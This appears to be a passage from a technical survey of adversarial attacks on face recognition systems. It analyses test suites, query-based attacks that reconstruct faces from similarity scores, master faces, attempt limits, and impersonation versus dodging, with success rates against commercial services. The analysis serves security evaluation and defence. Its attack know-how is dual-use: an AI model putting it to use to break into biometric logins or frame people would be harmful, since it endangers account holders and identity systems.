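Without one, a test can miss weaknesses in a defence such as Team-Roma's blur. Cherepanova and colleagues tried Gaussian blur as a defence against their own attack on face recognition. It defeated noise they had computed without blur, but failed when they included blur in the calculation. An attacker who knew about Team-Roma's blur could do the same, and might succeed far more often than SI-FGSM, which succeeded 14% of the time.

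Even testers who try to adapt their attacks often don't go far enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had attempted adaptive tests. They found no single strategy that worked on all thirteen, and concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A fixed collection of images, however large, can't replace designing attacks for each defence.

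A fixed image matches the situation of someone who alters their photographs before posting them online, as in the study of face detectors by Croft and colleagues. That person can't change the copies a company has already collected, so the alterations have to keep working even if the company later adds a blur. The challenge is a fairly realistic test for people who rely on this kind of protection, but it is too easy a test for a bank whose attackers can keep submitting new images.

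### How RobFace selects its images

The challenge's organisers selected attacks for their variety. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, selected individual images for their ability to predict the result of a more expensive test. They wanted operators to be able to retest a system after every update without computing new attacks. Their method has four steps:

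1. Collect attack images that transfer between face recognition systems, using many types of perturbation. These include noise under four norms, glasses, hats and masks, and changes in lighting, rotation and lens distortion.
2. Measure the robustness of several known systems with full attacks and with a mathematical estimate.
3. For each type of perturbation, search for a subset of images on which the systems' results closely follow those measurements.
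4. Run any new system once on the selected images.

An image that fools every known system or none of them doesn't help compare them, because it adds the same amount to every system's score. Suppose full attacks show that systems A and B are weak and C, D and E are strong. An image that fools only A and B supports that ranking, while one that fools only C and D contradicts it. The search has to find a combination of images whose total scores put the systems in the right order, with roughly the right spacing between them.

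The mathematical estimate concerns the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. If f is the network, the constant is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of images x and x′. Suppose an attacker has to move an embedding by at least 0.6 to change the system's decision. If L is 0.3, the change to the image must have a norm of at least 2. A smaller L therefore guarantees more robustness. Computing L exactly is impractical for large networks, so Zhang and Sun used CLEVER, a method that estimates it from gradients at sampled points near an image. The estimate doesn't carry the guarantee that the exact value would.

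### How well the suite predicts full attacks

Zhang and Sun used nine face recognition systems, five of them to tune the selection. The correlation between RobFace's scores and the results of full PGD attacks ranged from 0.90 to 0.99 across perturbation types. On systems not used for tuning, it was 0.95 ± 0.05.

These correlations are high, but they rest on few systems. Five of the nine were used for tuning, which leaves four for an independent check. If four systems have unrelated, normally distributed scores, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so chance alone would produce 0.95 or more about once in forty tries. Repeating the check with other perturbations adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same few systems appear each time. A test on twenty new systems would be much more convincing.

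The agreement with CLEVER was weaker, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.63. Zhang and Sun describe the suite in their summary as strongly correlated with both kinds of measurement, but these figures don't support that for CLEVER's Lipschitz estimate. Even with all nine systems, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Because CLEVER is an estimate, the weak agreement might be due to error in CLEVER as much as in RobFace.

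A high correlation also doesn't show whether the scores are at the right level. Suppose four systems withstand full attacks on 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of images, and a suite gives them scores of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The correlation is 1, but an operator who read the last score as a success rate would think the fourth system resisted 80% of attacks when it resisted only 20%. The operator could use the suite to identify the strongest of the four systems, but not to judge whether that system is strong enough.

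### Speed and secrecy

RobFace makes testing more than 200 times faster than existing methods. It runs the network only once per image, whereas a PGD attack runs it in every round. It also works on systems whose gradients the tester can't obtain, such as commercial services. The comparison leaves out the time needed to build the suite, which only has to be built once.

Developers may train their systems on the images in a published suite. To prevent this, Zhang and Sun let the tester generate a new version from a secret random seed. In their test, tuning a system to a known version raised its score on that version from 0 to 0.98, but the system scored 0.52 on a version made with another seed.

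The secret seed therefore removed about half of the apparent gain. The rest could be a real improvement, since training on attack images is a form of adversarial training, or it could come from similarities between the images in the two versions. A full PGD attack on the tuned system would show which explanation is right.

Carlini and colleagues say that a secret a defence relies on should be easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. Both conditions also make sense for a secret test. A new seed meets the first condition. Whether the test meets the second depends on how the tester uses the suite, because a developer who could submit hundreds of versions of a system and receive a score for each could gradually tune it to the hidden images.

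The IJCB challenge was similarly protected only until it ended. Youverse then released the dataset and the attack software, so developers can now train on images with grid lines and flipped bits. A future system's good score on the challenge will therefore be weaker evidence that it can handle an unfamiliar attack.

### What a fixed set can establish

Like the surrogate attacks in FACESEC, a fixed set of images gives only an upper bound on robustness. A system that fails on images within the threat model is certainly vulnerable, but one that passes may still fail against an attack made for it. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) present 216,000 ready-made attack images for testing programs that detect AI-generated pictures, and they describe passing as "necessary, not sufficient" for robustness. They computed the images on an ensemble of seven detectors, so the images depend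 less on one surrogate than the challenge's images did.

A fixed set of attack images can also rank systems wrongly. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that a transfer attack's success depends heavily on how similar the surrogate is to the target. A system can therefore look robust only because its weaknesses differ from the surrogate's. The challenge doesn't guard against this, because all its gradient-based images came from one model.

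RobFace reduces the problem by checking its rankings against full attacks on several systems, but that check covers only systems like those. A new defence could change how a system responds to ready-made images without making it harder to attack directly. Similarly, JPEG compression in RobFR helped only against the weaker attacks. For an operator who retests the same kind of network after each update, RobFace's ranking may be reliable enough to catch a weaker version. After adding a new defence, the operator would need to run full attacks again, including some designed to defeat that defence.

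## Attackers who can query the system or try to log in

The black-box attackers in FACESEC and RobFR compute an image on their own networks and submit it to the target, but learn nothing from the target's answers. Many real attackers can learn from them, since a face comparison service may return a similarity score and a login screen shows whether it accepted the face, though it usually allows only a few attempts.

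How useful these answers are depends on three things:

- **Content.** An embedding is several hundred numbers, a score is one number, and a yes or no is a single bit.
- **Quantity.** A paid service may answer thousands of queries, while a login screen may lock after five failures.
- **Whose face the answer concerns.** A score against the victim's stored photograph gives information about the victim. A score between two of the attacker's own photographs gives information only about the network.

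### Thousands of yes-or-no answers

Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, published what they believed was the first attack on face recognition to use only yes-or-no answers. Such answers give no gradient, because a small change to the image usually leaves the answer the same. The attack therefore works towards the attacker's original photograph by trial and error:

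1. Start with an image that already gets the desired answer: random noise for dodging, or the victim's photograph for impersonation.
2. Add a random change and a small step towards the original photograph.
3. Keep the new image if it still gets the desired answer and is closer to the original.
4. Repeat, favouring the kinds of change that worked before.

The small step in the second stage is essential because, with 37,632 pixel values to change, a random direction is almost always close to perpendicular to the one the attacker needs.

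The attack is designed so that every finished image succeeds, so Dong and colleagues report the size of the change instead of a success rate. The table gives their averages for ArcFace, over 500 LFW pairs for each goal, converted to root-mean-square levels out of 255. The last column is for the boundary attack, an older method.

| Queries | Dodging | Impersonation | Dodging, boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|
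| 1,000 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 39.5 |
| 5,000 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 32.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

After 100,000 queries, the change needed to dodge ArcFace was close to the median of 0.79 for RobFR's strongest white-box attack. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different thresholds and averages, but it suggests that keeping the network secret gives little protection against someone with unlimited queries. A commercial service from Tencent was harder to fool, with an average change of about 13 levels over ten impersonation pairs and at most 10,000 queries each.

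This attack is a poor model of a break-in. For impersonation, the attacker needs a photograph of the victim that the system accepts, and anyone who could submit that photograph to a login page would get in on the first try. The remaining queries only make the image look like someone other than the victim, which matters when a person also inspects it. Many of those queries would count as failed logins, because the method adjusts its steps so that only about one candidate in five succeeds.

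### Embeddings and scores

The attacker in *SAP-DIFF* receives the target system's embedding of each image they submit. They use an image generator to design a pattern for a face mask, starting from a blend of their own face and the victim's. In tests on ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet, with 500 pairs from each of two photo collections, the masks succeeded in 93.2% to 98.0% of impersonation attempts. The average number of queries ranged from 11 to 54.

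These counts may not describe a black-box attack. In the published algorithm, each round follows the gradient of an objective that includes the target network's output. An attacker who sees only embeddings can't compute that gradient directly, and the paper doesn't explain how the attacker estimates it. If the software computed it through the target network, the attacker had full access, and each "query" was a round of white-box optimisation. The method also can't work directly on services that return only scores.

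*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* describes an attacker who prepares 100 face images and obtains a score for each one against the victim's face. No image depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can submit them all in one batch and avoid sending the long series of slightly altered images that some services watch for.

The scores locate the victim's embedding much as distances to known landmarks locate a point on a map. If y is that embedding and the rows of A are the embeddings of the attacker's images, the scores are

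s = Ay.

A typical embedding has 512 numbers, so 100 equations determine only the part of y that lies in the directions covered by the 100 images. For k images and an embedding of d numbers in a random direction, the average squared cosine similarity between y and this part is k/d. With k = 100 and d = 512, this gives a typical similarity of √(100/512), or about 0.44, which is above the 0.284 threshold for ArcFace in RobFR.

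The attacker doesn't know how the target network embeds the 100 images, so they use embeddings from their own network. This works because well-trained networks arrange faces in similar ways. Another network then turns the estimated embedding into a picture. If the 100 images all show men, the picture will also show a man, even when it matches a woman.

The table gives success rates in percent on Amazon's face comparison service. An image counts as a success only if it matches the victim and has the chosen gender.

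| Victims from | Generated face | No queries, default threshold (0.8) | 100 queries, default threshold | 100 queries, threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Male | 48.0 | 91.5 | 6.0 |
| LFW | Female | 23.8 | 86.5 | 4.5 |
| FairFace | Male | 0.01 | 93.9 | 13.7 |
| FairFace | Female | 0 | 91.0 | 12.3 |

Besides the 100 queries, the attacker needs scores for 4,950 different pairs of their own images to correct for differences between the two networks. They can reuse these scores for every victim. Without the correction, success at the default threshold fell to between 58% and 72%.

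The researchers also used the method to create fake profiles on dating apps, with generated pictures that looked like other people but matched the researchers' own faces. The researchers then passed the apps' live identity checks, sometimes with a profile picture of a different gender. Limiting attempts gives little protection here, because the attacker chooses the stored picture and can prepare it outside the app.

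### High-security thresholds

The same geometry suggests that a strict threshold should stop an attacker with 100 queries. The attacker needs about dτ² images to reach a cosine threshold τ on average. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a false match rate of one in a million requires thresholds of about 0.52 to 0.55 on the networks it tested. At those thresholds, the attacker would need roughly 140 to 160 images.

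They still succeeded with 100 because real face embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, so images chosen along the directions of greatest variation capture more of a typical face. In a test that removed other sources of error, choosing images this way raised the average similarity from 0.53 to 0.64. Kim and colleagues also improved the correction between networks and the step that turns an embedding into a picture.

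The attacker knows nothing about the victim or the target network, but can obtain 100 scores against the victim's stored face. On Amazon's service, at the threshold of 99 out of 100 that Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the attack succeeded for 92.8% to 96.9% of faces, depending on the dataset. An earlier attack, rerun with 100 queries, succeeded for at most 0.33%. On LFW, better query images and the improved correction raised the rate from 0.33% to 56.1%, and adding the better picture generator raised it to 92.8%.

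Against three public networks, at a false match rate of one in a million, the attack's success rate ranged from 32.6% to 89.3%. It was lowest against the network that differed from the attacker's own in architecture, loss function and training data.

An attack's success depends as much on its method as on the number of queries. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) describes an attack that repeatedly refines a face using similarity scores, and Kim and colleagues list an attack of this kind as using 20,000 queries. When they limited three iterative methods to 100 queries, success reached only about 1%, even at a false match rate of 0.01%. Their own attack began to work at Amazon's threshold of 99 after about 50 queries.

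The generated faces often look unlike the victim, but some scored higher than a second genuine photograph of that person. All these tests used digital files. An attacker at a camera would also have to get past any check that a live person is present.

### One face for many people

Universal impersonation, which FACESEC left open, can mean one design that lets many wearers pass as the same victim, or one face that passes as many victims.

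*SAP-DIFF* tested the first kind by digitally placing masks made for particular victims on 500 other faces. ArcFace accepted the wearer as the victim in 73.0% of cases, CosFace in 85.6% and FaceNet in 99.2%. The mask's pattern starts as a blend that includes the victim's face, so the attack may succeed partly by covering the wearer with the victim's features. A test with an ordinary picture of the victim's mouth and nose on the mask would show how much the optimisation added.

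A master face is an image meant to match many people, so the attacker needs no photograph of the victim. In *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021), Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf used a face generator to search for such images. Their program kept the faces that matched the most people, made variations of them and tested those. After finding one master face, the program removed the people who matched it and searched for another to match the rest.

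At a false match rate of about 0.1%, nine master faces matched 40% to 60% of the 5,749 people in LFW, but they were tested on the same people and the same older networks used to find them. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) later reported state-of-the-art coverage in the same setup, using nearly invisible changes to a face of the attacker's choice.

Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* that master faces come from crowded regions of the embedding space. They also found that the faces could generally still match several people in simulated presentations to a camera.

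*On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) then tested published master faces on six newer networks. At a false match rate of 0.1%, each face matched an average of 0.01% to 0.31% of the people in a collection, compared with the 17% to 22% that Shmelkin and colleagues had reported for people left out of the search. The new scores were close to those for random pairs of strangers.

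That test changed both the age of the networks and the attacker's access to them, so it doesn't show that newer networks have no master faces. Terhörst and colleagues also argued from geometry that if a network separated people perfectly, a master face could match only a small share of them. As embeddings gain dimensions, the number of people who can be told apart grows exponentially, while the number that one face can match grows much more slowly. But they extrapolated this from embeddings with 3 to 10 dimensions, and real networks don't separate people perfectly.

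### Five, ten or thirty attempts

An attacker without any special method can simply try random faces. If f is the false match rate and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of Q faces matches is

1 − (1 − f)^Q ≈ Q · f.

At a false match rate of 0.1%, ten attempts therefore have about a 1% chance of producing at least one match. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, use this as the baseline that any serious attack has to beat. They report that earlier master faces did no better on modern systems under their threat model, but they base this on previous studies and didn't rerun those attacks.

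The attacker doesn't know who the victim is, and the login system reveals only whether each attempt succeeds. However, the operator built the login on a commercial face recognition service that the attacker can also buy access to. The attacker can use the service to get scores between their own photographs, but not scores for the victim's stored face.

Those scores are enough to map the network's embedding space. The cosine similarities between many faces determine how their embeddings are arranged, apart from a rotation or reflection, which doesn't affect which faces lie close together. The attacker can then look for Q points that put as many people as possible within matching distance of at least one point, and generate a face for each point.

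The table gives the percentage of the 10,572 people in CASIA-WebFace whom at least one generated face matched. ElasticFace is a public network that stands in for a commercial service.

| False match rate | Attempts | Random faces, expected | ElasticFace | Amazon's service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 3.0 | 12.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
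| 0.01% | 10 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| 0.01% | 30 | 0.30 | 2.20 | 1.04 |

The attack clearly beats chance, but most attempts still fail. The rates for Amazon's service assume unusually low match thresholds. Paik and colleagues measured false match rates of 0.1% and 0.01% at thresholds of about 23 and 45 out of 100, while the service's default is 80. At a threshold of 69, where the false match rate was 0.001%, thirty attempts matched only 0.15% of people. An operator who kept the default would face a lower risk.

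Their largest improvement over random faces, a factor of 9.5, is also based on few matches. With five attempts on ElasticFace at a false match rate of 0.001%, the attack matched about six LFW faces. The factor for the same setting on CASIA-WebFace was 4.

Some of the gain comes from the better search rather than the purchased scores. When Paik and colleagues designed the faces on a different public network, ten attempts matched 3.6% of people on ElasticFace and 1.8% on Amazon's service, at a false match rate of 0.1%. Master faces can therefore exist for modern networks, and some work on systems the attacker has never queried.

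Paik and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on Amazon's service to errors in converting its scores into cosine similarities. But to save money, they also used a less detailed map for that test and skipped a final refinement of the faces, so the cause is uncertain.

### How attempt limits and hidden scores change the threat

Hiding scores from users blocks attacks that rely on similarity scores against a stored face, unless the attacker is an insider who can read them. It doesn't stop Paik and colleagues' attack, which uses scores from a separate account with the same service. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* suggests that hiding scores might conflict with the right to an explanation in EU law, but an operator could presumably explain a decision to a verified customer without showing a score to everyone who tries to log in.

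A limit on attempts stops the method of Dong and colleagues, which needs thousands of answers from the system. It is less effective against master faces, because the attacker can prepare them all in advance. The attacker would learn little from a failed attempt anyway, because at a false match rate of 0.01% it rules out only about one person in ten thousand.

How an operator counts attempts also matters. If the count resets every day, a limit of five allows 150 attempts in a month. If the limit applies to each account separately, the attacker can move on to the next account. At the rates above for Amazon's service with a false match rate of 0.01%, five attempts on each of 1,000 accounts would open 1.6 accounts on average, compared with 0.5 for random faces.

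Identification systems multiply the risk in a single attempt, because the attacker can match anyone who is enrolled. If a set of faces has a chance ρ of matching one person, its chance of matching at least one of N people is

1 − (1 − ρ)^N,

assuming that the matches are independent. At a door with 100 enrolled people and a false match rate of 0.01%, ten random faces would succeed about 9.5% of the time. With ρ = 0.33%, the rate for Amazon's service in the table, the figure rises to about 28%.

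Operators can also make the scores less useful to attackers. Paik and colleagues suggest adding random noise to them, but did not test this. Kim and colleagues tested their attack on two networks trained in different ways, at a false match rate of one in a million. The attack succeeded 41.3% of the time against the network trained to spread embeddings more evenly, and 0.13% of the time against the one trained for stricter thresholds. In the second case, however, the attacker still used an ordinary network as the surrogate, and a surrogate trained in the same way as the target might work much better.

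## Is impersonation harder than dodging?

Most evaluations of face recognition conclude that impersonation is harder than dodging. Yang and colleagues say this in their paper on RobFR, and Tong and colleagues and Tremoço and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their own tests. But on 14 of the 15 networks in RobFR, attackers with full access to the network needed a smaller change to the image for impersonation than for dodging. Which is harder depends largely on the system's threshold and on whether the attack has to transfer from another network.

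### One victim among a hundred people

The closed-set tests in FACESEC show the widest gap between dodging and impersonation. Each attacker was assigned one victim, the next person in a numbered list of 100, and an impersonation counted as a success only if the classifier labeled the attacker as that victim. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the five systems, with dodging first and impersonation second.

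| Attack | Nothing known | Training set known | Architecture known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 75.6 / 15.8 | 78.8 / 21.8 | 91.4 / 58.2 | 97.8 / 96.6 |
| Glasses | 10.8 / 0.8 | 13.0 / 0.8 | 54.8 / 8.4 | 99.2 / 81.6 |
| Stickers | 2.2 / 0.2 | 2.6 / 0.0 | 39.6 / 4.4 | 97.4 / 80.4 |
| Face mask | 27.6 / 0.6 | 35.8 / 0.8 | 67.6 / 7.2 | 99.6 / 81.8 |

When the attacker knew nothing about the system, impersonation succeeded 0% to 2% of the time on each system with wearable objects and 11% to 23% with noise. With full knowledge, impersonation succeeded almost as often as dodging when the attacker used noise, but not when the attacker used wearable objects. On the two deepest ArcFace systems, impersonation with wearable objects succeeded in 50% to 73% of attempts, while dodging succeeded in at least 94%.

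Much of the gap in difficulty between impersonation and dodging comes from how the task is defined. A closed-set classifier names exactly one person, so an attacker who is identified as the victim has also avoided being identified as themselves. The best possible dodging attack can therefore never do worse than the best possible impersonation attack. In a classifier with 100 people, any of the 99 wrong names counts as a successful dodge, but only one of them counts as a successful impersonation.

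Two results seem to break this rule, both for attackers with full knowledge of VGGFace. Attacks using noise or stickers always succeeded at impersonation, but dodging succeeded only 94% of the time with noise and 98% with stickers. An attacker who wanted to dodge could have used the impersonation images, so the lower dodging rates reflect a weakness in the search for dodging images. This may be because when a classifier is almost certain of the right answer, its error hardly changes with the image, which can leave the attack without a usable gradient.

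The lowest impersonation success rates are close to what chance would produce. Attackers who knew nothing about the system and used wearable objects succeeded in 8 of 1,500 impersonation attempts. The corresponding dodging attacks caused 203 misidentifications. If each of those had matched the attacker to a random wrong person, about two would have matched the assigned victim.

The fixed assignment also makes impersonation look harder than it would be for an attacker who would accept any of the 99 other accounts and could pick the victim who was easiest to imitate. This choice seems to matter a great deal, since in Sharif and colleagues' tests of printed glasses, each pairing of wearer and victim worked either most of the time or rarely.

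### Comparing two photographs

In verification, a dodging attacker no longer has the advantage of 99 acceptable wrong answers, because an attacker has to break one match to dodge or create one to impersonate.

Tong and colleagues still found impersonation harder in their open-set tests. When the attacker used a surrogate, most impersonation attacks with wearable objects succeeded less than 10% of the time, while most dodging attacks with glasses and stickers succeeded about 20% of the time. The strict threshold in these tests makes dodging easier.

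Yang and colleagues used the most accurate threshold for each network, and their results with full access suggest the opposite. The table gives the median change needed under Carlini and Wagner's attack, in averaged L2 levels out of 255. It lists the networks from the strictest threshold to the loosest, with each threshold converted to a cosine similarity. Networks whose names end in "IR" share the IResNet50 architecture.

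| Network | Threshold (cosine) | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation ÷ dodging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-IR | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| FaceNet | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 1.13 |
| SphereFace-IR | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| SphereFace | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Softmax-IR | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| ArcFace | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| ArcFace-IR | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
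| CosFace | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| CosFace-IR | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| MobileFace | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| MobileNet | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

In the white-box tests, FaceNet was the only network on which impersonation needed a larger change than dodging. This held for every attack and norm, so the pattern isn't specific to one method. The yes-or-no query attack of Dong and colleagues also needed slightly smaller changes to impersonate than to dodge when it targeted ArcFace.

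### How the threshold changes the answer

Suppose two photographs of the same person typically have a cosine similarity of 0.70, and photographs of two strangers 0.05. If the threshold is τ, a dodging attacker has to lower the score by 0.70 − τ, and an impersonator has to raise it by τ − 0.05.

At a threshold of 0.19, like ResNet50's, an impersonator has to move the score by only 0.14, while a dodging attacker has to move it by 0.51. At 0.42, like FaceNet's, impersonation requires a change of 0.37 and dodging 0.28. The two distances are equal at a threshold of 0.375, the midpoint.

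This explains most of the table. Impersonation becomes harder relative to dodging as the threshold gets stricter, and FaceNet, the one exception, has the second-strictest threshold. The correlation between the threshold and the ratio in the last column is about 0.58 across the fifteen networks.

AM-IR does not fit this explanation. It has the strictest threshold, so impersonation should be harder than dodging, but impersonation needed only two thirds as much change. Without AM-IR, the correlation would be about 0.9. Excluding a network after seeing the result is not a valid way to test the explanation, but it shows how far AM-IR departs from the others.

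AM-IR and CosFace-IR have the same architecture, and Yang and colleagues note that their loss functions have the same formula. Their ratios are almost identical, at 0.66 and 0.65, but AM-IR's threshold is 0.46 and CosFace-IR's is 0.22. AM-IR may give higher scores to all pairs, including strangers, in which case its threshold would be no further from the strangers' scores than CosFace-IR's is. This suggests that the explanation should account for where the threshold lies between the strangers' scores and the same-person scores, which can't be determined from the threshold alone.

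The distances also predict the size of the effect poorly. In the illustrative scores for ResNet50, impersonation has to cover about a quarter of the distance that dodging does, but the measured change for impersonation was 70% as large as for dodging. A given amount of noise evidently doesn't move the score equally far in both directions.

With the same illustrative scores and a threshold of 0.53, which is within the range Kim and colleagues gave for a false match rate of one in a million, an impersonator would have to move the score by 0.48 and a dodging attacker by only 0.17. The finding that impersonation is easier therefore depends on RobFR's lenient thresholds and probably wouldn't hold at a bank.

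The order also reverses for the six adversarially trained networks in RobFR. With the ArcFace loss, for example, the median change needed under Carlini and Wagner's attack was 1.86 for dodging and 2.35 for impersonation. Under the iterative L-infinity attack, impersonation was harder on four of the six. One reason may be the errors these networks make without any attack. In the later study of generated faces, what is probably the same ArcFace model had a false rejection rate about twice its false acceptance rate. About twice as many dodging attempts as impersonation attempts therefore succeed without any perturbation, which lowers the median for dodging.

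### Dodging transfers better

Dodging usually succeeds more often than impersonation when attackers compute the image on a surrogate model. When Yang and colleagues attacked Microsoft's service this way, for example, the success rate for dodging was about 12 percentage points higher.

In a fuller comparison, Li and Shao tested three groups of four networks, using each network as a surrogate against the other three in its group. With the ordinary momentum attack and a budget of 8, dodging succeeded more often than impersonation in 32 of the 36 combinations, with an average success rate of 83% compared with 69%. In each of the other four, the gap was under 3 points.

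The likely reason is that noise fitted to one network moves a face's embedding on another network partly in unintended directions. Almost any large movement takes the embedding away from those of the person's other photographs, which is enough for dodging, but few movements bring it close to a particular victim's embedding, as impersonation requires.

The threshold still matters in these tests. In the group with the four best-known models, dodging led impersonation by an average of 33 points against FaceNet, 19 against SphereFace, 18 against ArcFace and 17 against CosFace. Their thresholds in RobFR follow the same order, from strictest to loosest.

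Whether impersonation or dodging succeeds more often can depend on the budget. When Li and Shao computed images on MobileFace and tested them on ResNet50 with a budget of 4, impersonation succeeded in 42.6% of attempts and dodging in 31.3%. With a budget of 8, impersonation succeeded in 82.3% and dodging in 89.4%. When the threshold is low, a stranger's score is already close to it, so a small change may be enough for impersonation, while dodging needs a larger one. At the higher budget, most dodging attempts succeed, and the remaining impersonation failures mainly involve victims who are hard to imitate.

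They also computed images on three surrogates at once, again with a budget of 4. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of landmark-guided cutout on the six networks outside the ensemble. The thresholds are those in RobFR for networks with the same names, and may differ slightly from those Li and Shao used.

| Target | Threshold (cosine) | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace-IR | 0.36 | 66.9 | 61.2 |
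| SphereFace | 0.35 | 56.6 | 49.4 |
| CosFace | 0.25 | 47.3 | 45.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.23 | 58.8 | 58.3 |
| CosFace-IR | 0.22 | 61.6 | 81.5 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 0.19 | 59.3 | 77.7 |

Dodging succeeded more often than impersonation on the two networks with the strictest thresholds, and the two were nearly equal on the middle two. On the two networks with the loosest thresholds, impersonation's success rate was 18 to 20 points higher. Six networks are a small sample, but these results support the threshold explanation independently of the white-box table.

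### The exception in the IJCB challenge

Tremoço and colleagues write that robustness scores were consistently higher for impersonation "across all teams". Only two of their four attack methods, PI-FGSM and SI-FGSM, were used for both impersonation and dodging, so the comparison has to be based on those two.

Three of the four entries fit the claim. Against SaeidUCC's system, however, impersonation succeeded about 6 points more often than dodging with both methods.

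The claim is therefore wrong as written, but we can learn little about attackers from the exception. The accuracy of SaeidUCC's system was close to chance even without an attack, so most of these apparent successes were probably mistakes it would have made anyway.

The result for the other three entries also holds for equal error rate, which lets the threshold move after the attack, so it doesn't depend on one choice of threshold. SI-FGSM dodging raised the equal error rate of Gradient Ascent's first entry from 12.9% to 15.0%. With SI-FGSM impersonation the rate was 12.5%, slightly lower than without an attack, so the impersonation images apparently had no effect on that system. Those images all came from a single ArcFace surrogate, a setup that should weaken impersonation most.

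### Matching two people at once

A verification system compares an image with each stored photograph separately, so one image can match both the attacker and the victim. Suppose the embeddings of two people have length one and a cosine similarity of s. The point halfway between them, scaled back to length one, has a similarity to each of

√( (1 + s) / 2 ).

For two strangers with s = 0.05, this is 0.72, well above every threshold in RobFR. An image with an embedding near that point would pass as either person. Therefore, in verification, unlike in a closed-set classifier, impersonation doesn't imply dodging.

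Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, found that ordinary impersonation attacks often produce images that match the victim but still match the attacker. They computed noise of up to 10 levels on MobileFace and tested it on two other networks, FaceNet and IR152, at a false match rate of 0.1%. The images matched the victim in 25.6% of attempts on average. They stopped matching the attacker in 18.2% of attempts on FaceNet and only 2.2% on IR152.

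The two dodging rates average 10.2%. Even if every image that dodged had also matched the victim, at least 60% of the successful impersonations would still have matched the attacker. A thief who used such an image to open a victim's account could leave evidence of their own identity.

However, the dodging test was unusually hard because Zhou and colleagues compared each altered image with the photograph they had made it from, so the similarity started at 1. Most other tests use a different photograph of the same person, where the similarity might start near 0.7. An investigator would normally have a different photograph too, so fewer of the altered images might match the attacker in practice.

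On MobileFace, to which the attack had full access, 99.2% of the images no longer matched the attacker. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attack with full access can push an image past both the attacker's and the victim's decision boundaries, while a transferred attack often stops near the victim's boundary with the image still matching the attacker.

An attacker can pursue both goals by combining them in one objective, but noise that helps one tends to undo the other. Zhou and colleagues reduce this conflict in three steps:

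1. Compute noise that brings the image closer to the victim and further from the attacker.
2. Remove the smallest changes, which contribute least to the result.
3. Fill the freed positions with new noise that gives more weight to dodging.

This raised dodging success to 36.4% on FaceNet and 7.3% on IR152, while average impersonation success rose slightly to 26.6%. Success at both goals can improve together, but on IR152 more than nine in ten images still matched the attacker.

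### What privacy tools should aim for

People who alter their photographs to avoid being identified don't need to pass as anyone else. Many privacy tools nevertheless try to make a system mistake the user for a chosen stranger, and their developers report how often this succeeds. Kwon and Zhang (2025), in *MASQUE*, argue that developers should measure dodging instead.

Their first reason is that impersonation measures the wrong outcome. If a company stores only the user's own photograph, resembling a stranger doesn't protect the user unless the altered photograph also stops matching the stored one. Their second reason is that a tool that lets users choose whom they resemble could help someone frame another person for a crime.

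The tests covered several tools on four networks and two collections of photographs, at a false match rate of 1%. Clip2Protect, which adds makeup based on a written description, has an impersonation version and a dodging version. The table gives the percentage of photographs that no longer matched the user.

| Tool | CelebA-HQ | VGG-Face2-HQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 6.0 | 18.8 | 12.4 |
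| Clip2Protect, impersonation | 14.8 | 22.9 | 18.9 |
| Clip2Protect, dodging | 45.3 | 23.3 | 34.3 |

On average, the impersonation version protected only 6.5 percentage points more photographs than doing nothing. The dodging version did much better on average, but only because of its results on CelebA-HQ. The two versions performed almost equally on the other collection.

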